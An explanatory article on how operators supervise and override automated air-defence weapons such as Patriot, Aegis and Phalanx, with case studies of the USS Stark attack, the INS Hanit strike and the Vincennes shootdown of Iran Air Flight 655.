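# Human supervision of automated weapon systems and failures of operator override

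## How automated weapons divide the work between machine and operator

An automated weapon system is a missile battery, ship's gun or similar weapon whose computers can find, follow and label targets, and in some settings fire at them, while a person supervises. Armed forces use them mainly for air defence, because an incoming missile leaves a crew too little time to work out each shot by hand. Three American systems have been in service since the 1980s. Patriot is an Army missile system that travels on trucks. Aegis is the combined radar, computer and missile system of Navy cruisers and destroyers. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun, a warship's last defence at close range. Each has an operator, meaning both the crew at the console and the commander who authorises fire. The operator can override the machine by stopping it, switching it off or changing the label it gave a target.

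Supervision of this kind can fail in opposite ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two disasters. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although the ship's Aegis system was working correctly. In Iraq in 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after the system misidentified the aircraft and the crews trusted it. Distinguishing such cases requires some knowledge of what the machine and the crew each do in the minute or so before a launch.

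### One engagement, step by step

Strictly, an engagement runs from the decision to fire until the weapon hits or misses, but most of the work comes before that decision. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, divides the sequence into six stages: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Suppose a Patriot battery is guarding an airfield and an unknown aircraft approaches. The battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control station, a truck-mounted shelter where the operators sit beside the computer that runs the weapon. The operators have set the system to semi-automatic mode, so it will find and rank targets but fire only with their approval.

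**Detection.** Patriot's radar searches the sky electronically, without an operator steering it. The operators contribute hours or days earlier, when the unit chooses where to park the radar and which way to point it. The radar covers only a sector, so objects approaching from behind don't appear on the screen.

**Tracking.** Once the radar has a firm detection, the computer opens a track, which is a continuous record of the object's assigned number, position, speed and height. The operator sees the track as a symbol moving across a display. The Aegis radar can hold more than 100 tracks at once, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

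The next step, target identification, is to decide whether the object is hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown. The evidence is the object's position, its speed, the radio and radar signals it emits, and whether it answers a coded radio query. Depending on the setting, either the computer classifies the object by itself or the operator does so using the same evidence. The operator may also have information that the computer lacks, such as a telephone call from the airfield about a damaged jet returning.

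For each dangerous track, the computer estimates what the object is heading for and where and when it would strike. It then ranks the threats by urgency and pairs each with a launcher. The operator can change the order but has little chance to redo the calculations when several objects are approaching at once.

In semi-automatic mode the system waits for approval to fire, but its operators may not have the authority to give it. Under what the Army calls centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise every engagement. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors engagements and steps in only by exception. A battery that has lost all contact with its headquarters fights on its own, under the last rules it received. Those rules include a weapons control status. "Weapons hold" permits fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, "weapons tight" only at targets identified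 as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly. An aircraft that remains "unknown" is therefore a permitted target under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

After the operator approves a shot, the computer sends a launch command to the chosen launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio. The missile then checks itself. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a U.S. Army manual chapter, a malfunction at any point in the countdown prevents the rocket motor from igniting. A launch in this mode therefore requires the operator's approval, but approval does not guarantee a launch.

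The operator has no part in steering a Patriot missile. The radar picks up the missile in flight and opens a two-way data link with it. The computer then steers it close to the target, where the missile's own seeker locks on. Older Patriot missiles explode near the target, while the newer PAC-3 destroys it by colliding with it.

Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for about 35 years. The order "hold fire" stops firing and, where the technology allows, prevents missiles already in the air from reaching the target. "Cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles in flight continue, so an operator who gives this order when meaning "hold fire" will not stop them. "Engage hold" prevents an automatic launch at one specified target and also does not affect missiles in flight.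 Operators of other weapons, such as guns, cannot stop a round after firing it.

The next step is assessment. If time permits, a crew can fire once, check the result and fire again. Otherwise, the unit may fire two missiles almost together, or at set intervals, without checking the first shot before firing the second.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

In manual mode, a person identifies targets and gives the order to fire, using data from the computer. In semi-automatic mode, the machine prepares the shot and a person approves it. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself at targets that meet preset criteria unless an operator stops it.

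The names can be misleading because identification and firing have separate settings. Kahn and colleagues explain that a Patriot crew can leave target identification to the computer or do it by hand, and can separately choose semi-automatic or automatic engagement. A crew in semi-automatic mode may therefore be approving shots at targets that the computer identified. A human still presses the button, but whether the operator has judged the target depends on how much of the underlying evidence they looked at first.

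Aegis operators control its automation through "doctrine statements" rather than a single switch. The U.S. Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* describes these as definitions of automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. One statement might send an identification query to every aircraft in a given area, and another might label tracks by position, speed and course. For firing, Auto SM (named after the Standard Missile) identifies threatening targets and alerts the crew to engage them manually, while Auto-Special launches without further human action unless someone stops it. A ship can have several statements active at once, so its level of automation depends on the combination.

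Phalanx is one of the more automated systems. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions the gun performs on its own. People mostly decide beforehand whether it should operate this way. The newer Block 1B version gives them more to do. Its control stations let operators visually track and identify targets before firing, according to *Last line of defense*, by the gun's maker, RTX.

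Hawley argues that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for people to take part at each step. But he thinks automatic mode is poorly suited to most of Patriot's other work, partly because of its origins. An engineer at the main contractor told him that Patriot's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, busier air, where mistaken identity is much more likely, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley also complains that the mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement while leaving the rest to the machine.

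The mode also determines what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator freezes, looks away or cannot decide, the weapon does not fire in semi-automatic mode but does fire in automatic mode.

### How many seconds there are

Time to override depends first on when the target comes into view. Some anti-ship missiles skim a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar. A standard approximation gives the distance at which they appear:

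d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, d comes to about 28 kilometres. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, covers that in a little over 90 seconds. One at 850 metres a second needs 32. These results agree with the ranges in Defencyclopedia's *How to shoot down anti ship missiles* (2014), a blog post that allows 60 to 120 seconds for subsonic missiles and 20 to 40 for supersonic ones.

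The operator can use only part of this time. Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile while it is still 10 kilometres away, and the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres a second (a round figure for illustration). The interceptor needs 11 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch within about 48 seconds of the slower missile's appearance. They have less than 10 seconds if the missile is the faster one, and the radar needs some of that time to confirm that the track is real.

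Ballistic missiles climb high, so ships can detect them from further away, but they arrive faster. American destroyers in the Red Sea faced them from late 2023, when the Houthis, a militia that controls part of Yemen, began firing on shipping. The captain of USS Mason told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the ship could detect such a missile one to two minutes out, which left the captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). The captain of another destroyer, USS Carney, gave a similar figure of 9 to 20 seconds from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound, whether it was within reach of their weapons, and whether any sailor was on deck near the launchers.

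The figures are even smaller at close range. Rev's transcript also mentions a destroyer that used its last-resort gun on a cruise missile a mile away. A subsonic missile covers a mile in about five seconds. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second at such targets, so it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in roughly 20 seconds of continuous fire.

All this limits what supervision can mean. A trained operator can confirm or refuse a recommendation in 10 seconds, but to check where it came from, the operator depends on what the sensors, the network and the stored criteria have already put on the display.

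### What target identification rests on

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio exchange in which the weapon system sends a coded query and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with expired codes, or because its wing is blocking the signal. The equipment that sends the query may also be faulty. The operator's console can look the same in all these cases as it does when the aircraft is hostile.

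A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned crews that IFF equipment might well be "functioning improperly" and advised them to have other aircraft take a look. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The U.S. Army still gives the lack of an appropriate friendly code as an example of grounds on which commanders may declare an aircraft hostile. Under time pressure, crews can therefore follow procedure correctly and still reclassify an aircraft from "unknown" to "hostile" because of a broken radio.

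Data links are the radio and cable networks through which units share their tracks. The main one in the American forces, Link 16, gives each participant time slots in which to transmit, and its radios need a clear line of sight unless something relays the signal. Patriot batteries use an internal link to their battalion, which connects to the outside networks, so a battery receives much of its information about the wider situation through the battalion.

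People notice when a link fails completely, and procedures exist for it, but partial failures are harder to spot. If one distant radar drops out of the network, the tracks that only it was reporting disappear, and the sky there looks empty on the display. Delayed data can show an aircraft where it was some seconds ago. Two units may report one aircraft under two track numbers, so that it appears as two aircraft. If one unit attaches a wrong label to a track, the label can spread to all the other units, where it may look like independent confirmation.

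Preset firing criteria are conditions that operators or programmers store in advance, such as a minimum speed and a course towards the ship. They are based on a guess about what threats will look like, so a friendly aircraft in a steep dive may meet the criteria for a missile, while a new kind of slow drone may not meet any. Hawley calls Patriot's firing logic "brittle" because it performs badly in unusual or ambiguous situations like these.

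Some criteria remove information from the operator's display. Aegis has a "drop-track" doctrine that deletes tracks resembling weather and other clutter. This is useful in stormy weather, but if a real target fits the description, the display won't show it. Combining sensors can also hide problems. The U.S. Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* explains that the Ship Self-Defense System, another Navy system, merges radar detections, intercepted signals and IFF into one composite track, then either recommends firing or, in automatic mode, fires. The composite is usually better than the separate inputs, but an operator who looks only at the composite may never learn that the sensors disagreed.

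### Two bad outcomes and three failures of override

A defensive engagement can fail because no one fires at a real threat or because the wrong target is fired on. Reducing the risk of one error tends to increase the risk of the other. If the criteria for firing are looser and the decision is faster, the defense stops more missiles but also hits more friendly aircraft.

A failure of override can lead to either outcome. The operator may fail to overrule the system when it is wrong, overrule it when it is right, or lack the practical means or time to overrule it. The examples in the table are invented.

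| Failure of override | No shot at a real threat | A shot at a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| The operator did not overrule the system when it was wrong | A ship's computer labels an attack drone as a flock of birds. A lookout reports engine noise, but the operator leaves the label alone. | A battery in semi-automatic mode labels a friendly jet with a dead transponder as hostile. The flight schedule on the desk lists that jet at that minute. The operator approves the shot. |
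| The operator overruled the system when it was right | The computer labels an incoming missile as hostile. The operator has had nine false alarms since midnight, takes this for a tenth and cancels the engagement. | The computer labels a rescue helicopter as friendly after a valid IFF reply. The operator has heard a rumour of captured transponders, changes the label to hostile and fires. |
| The operator had no practical means or time to overrule the system | A fault keeps a supersonic missile off the display until five seconds before impact. No weapon aboard can fire in time. | A gun in automatic mode opens fire on a friendly drone two seconds after it turns towards the ship. The operator reaches the switch when the burst has already left the barrel. |

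Real cases fit the grid less neatly. The hardest distinction to draw is between an operator who did not overrule the system and one who had no practical chance to. In the case of the friendly jet, the failure to refuse looks like a lapse if the operator had a minute and the schedule lay open on the desk. If the operator had eight seconds and the schedule was in a folder, it looks more like a lack of time. Unlike a later reviewer, the operator did not know which document mattered.

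Researchers have names for the attitudes behind some of these failures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, despite contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Overreliance is a broader term for relying on automation more than its performance justifies, for example by no longer monitoring it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call this misuse, and disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that research has found people prone to both misuse and disuse.

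These terms describe people, so they do not explain the bottom row of the table, where the operator's attitude made no difference. Not every case in the top row involves automation bias either, since an operator who accepts a wrong label with no evidence against it is acting on bad information.

After a real incident, military investigators usually have to sort this out. The armed force concerned, or the ministry above it, appoints officers and often technical specialists, who reconstruct the engagement from recorded data, radio traffic and interviews with the crew. They then issue a finding of cause, an official statement of why the failure happened. It may name a main cause, such as an operator's mistaken approval, and several contributing causes, such as a faulty transponder and a confusing display. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's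 performance in Iraq. Kahn and colleagues report that the board traced the friendly-fire incidents to a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and found fault with the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

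## USS Stark, 1987: a defensive gun left on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. The ship carried a Phalanx gun to defend against such missiles, but neither the gun nor any other weapon on board fired. Iraq and Iran were at war and attacking ships in the Gulf, and the United States regarded Iraq as close to an ally. Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian vessel inside Iran's declared war zone. American tracking data placed the ship 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987).

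Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal military investigation, whose findings the U.S. Navy (2018) has released in part. Congressional staff conducted a shorter inquiry, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987). Sharp had better access, because the four officers under investigation followed their lawyers' advice and made no statements to the congressional team in Bahrain.

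### From first detection to impact

An American radar plane was following the Iraqi jet more than an hour before the attack, and the destroyer USS Coontz relayed the jet's track to the Stark by data link. At 20:15 the Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, visited the combat information centre, where the crew ran the ship's sensors and weapons. He told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to keep a close eye on the track. Moncrief ran the ship's defence when the captain was elsewhere.

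At 20:55 Brindel, now on the bridge, asked why the ship's own radar did not show the aircraft. A sailor changed the range setting on the air-search radar, and at 20:58 it picked up the jet 70 nautical miles (about 130 kilometres) away. Brindel left for his cabin at about that time, and nobody told him that the radar had detected the jet.

At 21:02 a radar operator told Moncrief that the jet would pass about four miles from the ship. In the same minute the ship's electronic-warfare receiver picked up the jet's radar locking on to the Stark for several seconds. At 21:03, when the jet was 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and Moncrief answered, "No, wait."

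The jet turned towards the ship at 21:05, from 32.5 miles. On a radar display, an aircraft heading for the ship keeps a constant bearing while its range shrinks, but nobody in the room noticed the turn for about two minutes. The ship's second in command, executive officer Raymond Gajan, had come in a minute before the turn to discuss administrative matters with Moncrief. He saw that Moncrief was busy and waited near the chart table.

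At 21:07 the jet launched its first missile from 22.5 miles. A lookout reported a bright light on the horizon, which the crew first took for a surface vessel. Moncrief now saw the turn and had an ensign call the captain, who could not be found in his cabin or on the bridge. The ensign then went to man the unattended weapons control console and had to ask Gajan to get out of the chair.

Both of the Stark's radio warnings went out at about 21:08, when the first missile was already in the air and the jet was firing the second. At 21:09 the lookout called "missile inbound" over a telephone circuit. The call reached the bridge and a sailor wearing a headset in the combat information centre, but not Moncrief. The first missile hit the port side and did not explode. The second hit 20 to 30 seconds later and exploded. Each carried about 300 pounds of propellant into the crew's sleeping quarters,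 and Sharp found that the dud did more damage because it took its burning fuel deeper into the ship.

### The state of the ship's defences

Sharp's findings give the condition of each system when the first missile struck:

| Defence | State at impact | How it came to be so |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Standby throughout the attack | Its operator had left the room at 20:50. Neither Moncrief nor the senior fire-control technician moved it to manual anti-aircraft mode. |
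| Fire-control radars | One on standby, the other locked on to the jet | The absent gun operator was also responsible for the first. The senior technician locked on with the second at 21:09. |
| Decoy launchers, which throw up clouds of radar-reflecting chaff | Armed but not fired | A technician asked Moncrief's permission at 21:08, went on deck and armed them in about 45 seconds. |
| Standard missiles and 76 mm gun | Available, with no order to use them | The weapons control post was empty until 21:07. |

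The gun operator had gone to the toilet with the senior technician's permission, and neither had told Moncrief. A sailor went to look for the operator at 21:04. The officers also disagreed about the ship's readiness condition, which Moncrief and the ensign believed was "III White" and Brindel believed was "III Yellow".

The ship's air-search radar tracked the aircraft continuously from 21:01 until impact, and the electronic-warfare receiver twice detected the aircraft's radar locking on. But no sensor warned the crew of the missiles, which the lookout saw first. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a 1988 article comparing the two inquiries, offers several possible reasons. An Exocet is only 14 inches across, so the radar may have missed it leaving the aircraft. The receiver's software library may have been flawed or out of date. The receiver's main operator had also switched off the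 audible missile alarm, later saying that it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. Neither of the two sailors at the receiver saw a missile warning on the screen.

Investigators were puzzled at first that the Phalanx's own radar had given no warning. Brindel had said that the gun was in manual mode. *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted officials as saying that in this mode the gun would not fire but should still track targets and sound alarms. Sharp's finding that the gun was on standby may explain the lack of warning, although the Naval Institute article describes it as searching for targets even on standby.

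### Why crews keep automatic defences switched off

Three days after the attack, Brindel said the crew normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). American, Iraqi and other friendly aircraft flew over the Gulf every day, and no one had attacked an American warship there before. A gun on automatic would therefore have had many more chances to hit the wrong aircraft than to stop a missile. One commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that Brindel would have been derelict to use automatic mode.

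The Phalanx could shoot down friendly aircraft. In June 1996 one on a Japanese destroyer downed an American A-6E attack aircraft, though both crew members survived (The War Zone, *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*). An industry source quoted after the 1987 Stark attack thought the worry about such accidents was overdone because a crew could program the gun to look only for objects moving at rocket speed. Pentagon officials would not discuss whether the Stark's gun could be programmed this way.

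Even if Brindel was right about automatic mode, his argument supports manual mode rather than standby. Neither manual nor standby lets the gun shoot down a friendly airliner by itself, but manual also gives the crew a working radar and an alarm.

The shift from manual to standby has more ordinary causes. False alarms are one, as with the silenced receiver, and the strain of a long patrol is another. A Navy spokesman told Thompson (*Frigate's weapons turned off?*) that every American ship in the Gulf was at "Condition 3", with a third of the crew manning the weapons. Upkeep also mattered. The Stark's crew had not fired the gun for practice or calibration since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. A crew that seldom sees its gun work and has never needed it has little reason to notice that the gun is on standby.

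### Whether the gun could have stopped the missiles

Sharp's findings leave some doubt about whether the gun would have worked if the crew had switched it to automatic, though anonymous officials who spoke to the press in the first week were confident that it would have. The gun had intermittently failed one of its operating tests because of a badly connected wire in the circuits that measure its elevation. Brindel knew about the problem but did not report it up the chain of command, because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in an emergency setting called "battle short" and that a replacement part was on order.

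The ship's heading was a more serious obstacle. The Stark was steering 300 degrees and the missiles came from 270, so they approached 30 degrees to the left of the bow. According to the Naval Institute article, that is near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the missiles may have flown in along its blind zone. Switching the gun to automatic might have achieved nothing unless the crew also turned the ship. They would have had to turn early, because an Exocet crosses the gun's range of about a mile in seconds. The Stark held the same course from 20:58 until the second missile hit.

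The ship's Standard missiles could have engaged the aircraft, but not the Exocets. The Naval Institute article argues that decoys might have worked even if the crew launched them very late, and that the second missile caused the casualties. The claim about casualties is hard to reconcile with Sharp's damage findings. If the dud did more harm than the missile that exploded, decoys that diverted only the second missile would still have left a terrible fire.

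The two inquiries drew different conclusions from this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system, properly used, could have prevented the first hit. The House staff, quoted by Time, wrote that nothing the Stark could have done would have "foreclosed the possibility of a hit", though steps the crew did not take could have made one less likely. Given the wiring fault and the blind zone, the House staff's conclusion seems safer.

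### The finding of cause and the replies to it

Sharp found that the cause was human error, chiefly the captain's. Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and let the ship's readiness against air attack decline until the watch could not defend the ship. The committee's chairman, Les Aspin, attributed the attack to errors of omission by the Iraqi pilot as well as those aboard the ship (*Panel says errors caused Stark incident*, Stars and Stripes, 1987).

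Sharp recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, instead gave both men letters of reprimand after they accepted responsibility in writing. Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander, which cost him about $100,000 in lifetime pension, and Moncrief resigned with no pension. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* lists Kelso's reasons for leniency, including the unlikely source of the attack and both officers' heroism in saving the ship. Gajan received a less severe letter and lost his post on the Stark.

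Brindel's first defence was that the rules of engagement treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly and let him fire only at one that showed hostile intent. That is a fair reason for not shooting the jet down at 40 miles. But the rules, as quoted in the U.S. Navy findings, also included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack" and called for graduated steps beginning with a radio challenge. They did not stop Moncrief from sending the warning at 21:03, turning the ship, arming the decoys or putting a fire-control radar on the jet. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the Coontz, the ship's crew sent a radio challenge, turned broadside, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. That jet never turned towards the ship, so the episode is poor evidence that such steps deter a pilot, but it does show that a captain could take them under the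 same rules without firing.

The Naval Institute article makes a better case for the crew by distinguishing "authority" to act from an expectation that one will. The Gulf command worried most about mines and political embarrassment, and the controllers on the radar planes called Iraqi jets "strike support" rather than hostile. But the command's messages that week had also warned its ships that Iraqi attack flights were reaching further south and that there was a risk of an indiscriminate attack. Brindel attended a briefing on these messages the day before the Stark was hit.

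Brindel later blamed the equipment in a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. He admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but wrote that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Some evidence supports him. The air-search radar's automatic detection and tracking equipment was out of order, and in Navy trials against simulated Exocets on 14 May, which included a sister ship of the Stark, the sensors sometimes lost the incoming track. But the crew did not need to detect a missile to act, because they were tracking a jet on radar that was flying a known attack profile, had locked on to them and had then turned towards them.

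The equipment argument therefore explains the last two minutes better than the five before them. Brindel told reporters there were only a few seconds in which to respond, which is true if measured from the lookout's call. But the crew had four minutes from the jet's turn, and about seven from the first lock-on. He also said that two or three minutes passed between the second radio warning and the sighting of the missile, whereas Sharp's chronology places both warnings after the first launch. The Stark is an awkward case of failed override because the gun had taken no action for an operator to reverse, and the operators' failure was not switching it on while they had time.

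Brindel's last complaint was that the inquiry did not go "high enough". The Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted* reports his objection that the Atlantic Fleet allowed engine trials in the Gulf while the Pacific Fleet forbade them. The Stark had run one that evening. It was over by 20:57, so it can explain the captain's divided attention earlier but hardly the missed turn. Brindel was partly right about the inquiry's scope. The head of the Navy, endorsing Sharp's report, wrote that it focused "correctly" on the ship and that others were examining the chain of command separately.

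According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the command also revised its guidance to captains in the Gulf, stressing that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. A year later, in the same waters, USS Vincennes made the opposite error and shot down the airliner.

### INS Hanit, 2006

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit about ten nautical miles off Beirut. It killed four sailors and started a fire, but the ship returned to port under its own power. The Hanit carried a Phalanx and Barak missiles, both of which can shoot down incoming missiles. A junior officer, believing that the ship was in no danger, had shut down the main radar and parts of the defence system without telling the commander.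 The commander therefore had less chance to correct the mistake than Brindel, who knew that his gun was not on automatic.

The Israeli military inquiry found that the navy had no precise information about Hezbollah's weapons but had older information from which it could have concluded that the group had shore-to-ship missiles. It also found that the crew had not done enough to anticipate the threat, and criticised how the forces at sea had understood their situation. The navy reprimanded the ship's commander and four other officers and moved them to shore posts without command.

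The Israeli journalists Amos Harel and Avi Issacharoff later reported facts that shift more of the blame to people ashore. An intelligence officer had predicted in a 2003 lecture that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles. On the morning of the attack, another officer told the head of naval intelligence that ships on the blockade should allow for a Chinese-designed type, the C-802. Naval intelligence sent the ships no warning. The junior officer who switched off the radar misjudged the danger, but the navy had also given the crew an inaccurate picture of it.

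## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct radar data, wrong decision

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing along a civil airway from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis system had measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly, and consoles in the combat information center displayed both.

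Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments on them. His team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered, but had neither the flight recorder nor the wreckage, which only Iran could have supplied. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, set up its own inquiry at an extraordinary Council session that July. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) reprints its conclusions, including that the airline's crew were properly qualified and showed no sign of being unfit to fly.

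### From take-off to impact

The Vincennes was already fighting when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired on its helicopter, and at 10:13 Iranian time the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats. The Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 there the week before. American commanders had warned their ships of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. Fogarty also listed the Stark among Captain Will Rogers's concerns.

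Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Aegis detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. The crew labeled it "unknown assumed enemy", as a standing order required American ships to do for every track originating in Iran. The sailor who supervised target identification checked a list of commercial flights on his console, but the flight's delay made a match harder to find.

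At about 10:20 this supervisor reported a military transponder code that the ship's intelligence linked with Iranian F-14s. Another sailor labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens. In the same minute one of the ship's two guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks.

Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, Lustig, for the air picture. At 10:21 Lustig told the task force commander that an F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned back. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn it first. The commander had no usable live data of his own to check the identification. Around this time an officer who had seen the track climbing jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to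 acknowledge the report.

At 20 miles Rogers held fire, partly because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. He let the crew point a fire-control radar at it, which a fighter pilot might notice but an airliner normally has no equipment to detect. The range and altitude reports he received were correct until about 10:23:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports over an internal voice circuit, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles away.

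The Americans had broadcast nine warnings. Five went out on a military distress frequency, which an airliner would not normally monitor, and four on the civil distress frequency, the last of these from the frigate USS Sides. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the airline crew's failure to listen and respond "significantly negligent". An American notice to airmen had asked aircraft in the Gulf to keep a listening watch. But Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and two sets of air traffic controllers to monitor the civil distress frequency. He also found that the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. A pilot who heard a call to an "unidentified aircraft" at a stated course and speed had to work out that it was for him.

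### The tapes and the crew's account

Aircraft transponders answer identification queries in several modes. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, while Mode II is for military aircraft. The manufacturer told investigators that it had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment.

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100; several people also remembered Mode III, code 6675 |
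| Height | About 11,000 feet at 15 miles and 12,950 at launch, always climbing | 7,700 or 7,800 feet at around 15 miles, and falling |
| Speed | 380 to 385 knots in the last minute | 445 to 450 knots |
| Path | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3.35 miles from its centre line | Off the centre line, then veering towards the Montgomery |

At least one supervisor in the room had the correct altitude, reading about 10,300 feet at a last check when the aircraft was 22 miles away, and never saw it descend. Some of the wrong altitudes that others reported may have entered their memories after the shootdown. An air controller recalled 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, but Fogarty matched that figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, when it was falling into the sea.

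That cannot explain why Rogers heard of a descent before he fired. Several witnesses said he did, but the internal circuit that the coordinator used is not on the list of circuits the ship was recording. The evidence for the coordinator's exact words and their timing is therefore testimony from people who by then knew they had shot down an airliner.

### How a military code became attached to an airliner

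Fogarty's explanation for the false code involves the remote control indicator, a separate box on the identification supervisor's console that displayed transponder replies from whatever area of sky the operator had selected. When the supervisor selected the airliner at take-off, the box began displaying replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The airliner's symbol then moved across his screen, but the selected area did not move with it. He had to reset the range by hand to follow the aircraft, and he did not do so for almost 90 seconds.

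Any military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have replied in that time. A signal from the ground would not normally have reached a ship more than 40 miles away, but that morning layers of air near the sea surface were trapping radio waves and carrying them well beyond their usual range. The supervisor saw code 1100 and thought it came from the aircraft he had selected.

Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the code, so this explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits the known settings and weather. It also explains why the central Aegis computer never attached a Mode II reply to the track. The tactical information coordinator queried the tracked aircraft again after the F-14 report and got only Mode III. That result should have weakened the identification as an F-14, though it did not refute it, because military aircraft can also use Mode III.

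Crowe argued that misidentifying the aircraft as an F-14 was not a critical mistake, since the track would otherwise have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This accurately describes the standing order, which General George Crist, who headed the regional command, then moved to correct. But it understates how the F-14 label affected everyone's reasoning. Once the crew had a type of aircraft in mind, they stopped questioning whether it was a fighter and tried to work out what it was doing. The task force commander gave the F-14 identification as one of his grounds for agreeing to the engagement, and one of the ship's warnings on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian F-14".

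### How a climbing aircraft came to be descending

The large screens in front of Rogers and Lustig showed a track's position, course and speed but could not show its height. Height appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, and an operator had to compare it with an earlier number from memory to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had either misread his display, swapping height for range, or called out ranges that his listeners took for heights. This is plausible because at 12 miles the aircraft was at about 12,400 feet, so "twelve" was right for both miles and thousands of feet. As it came closer, a count of "eleven, ten, nine" would have matched its range but not its height. However, the coordinator testified that he had reported a decline in height, and three others on watch supported him, though Crowe noted that they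 may not have reached that belief independently.

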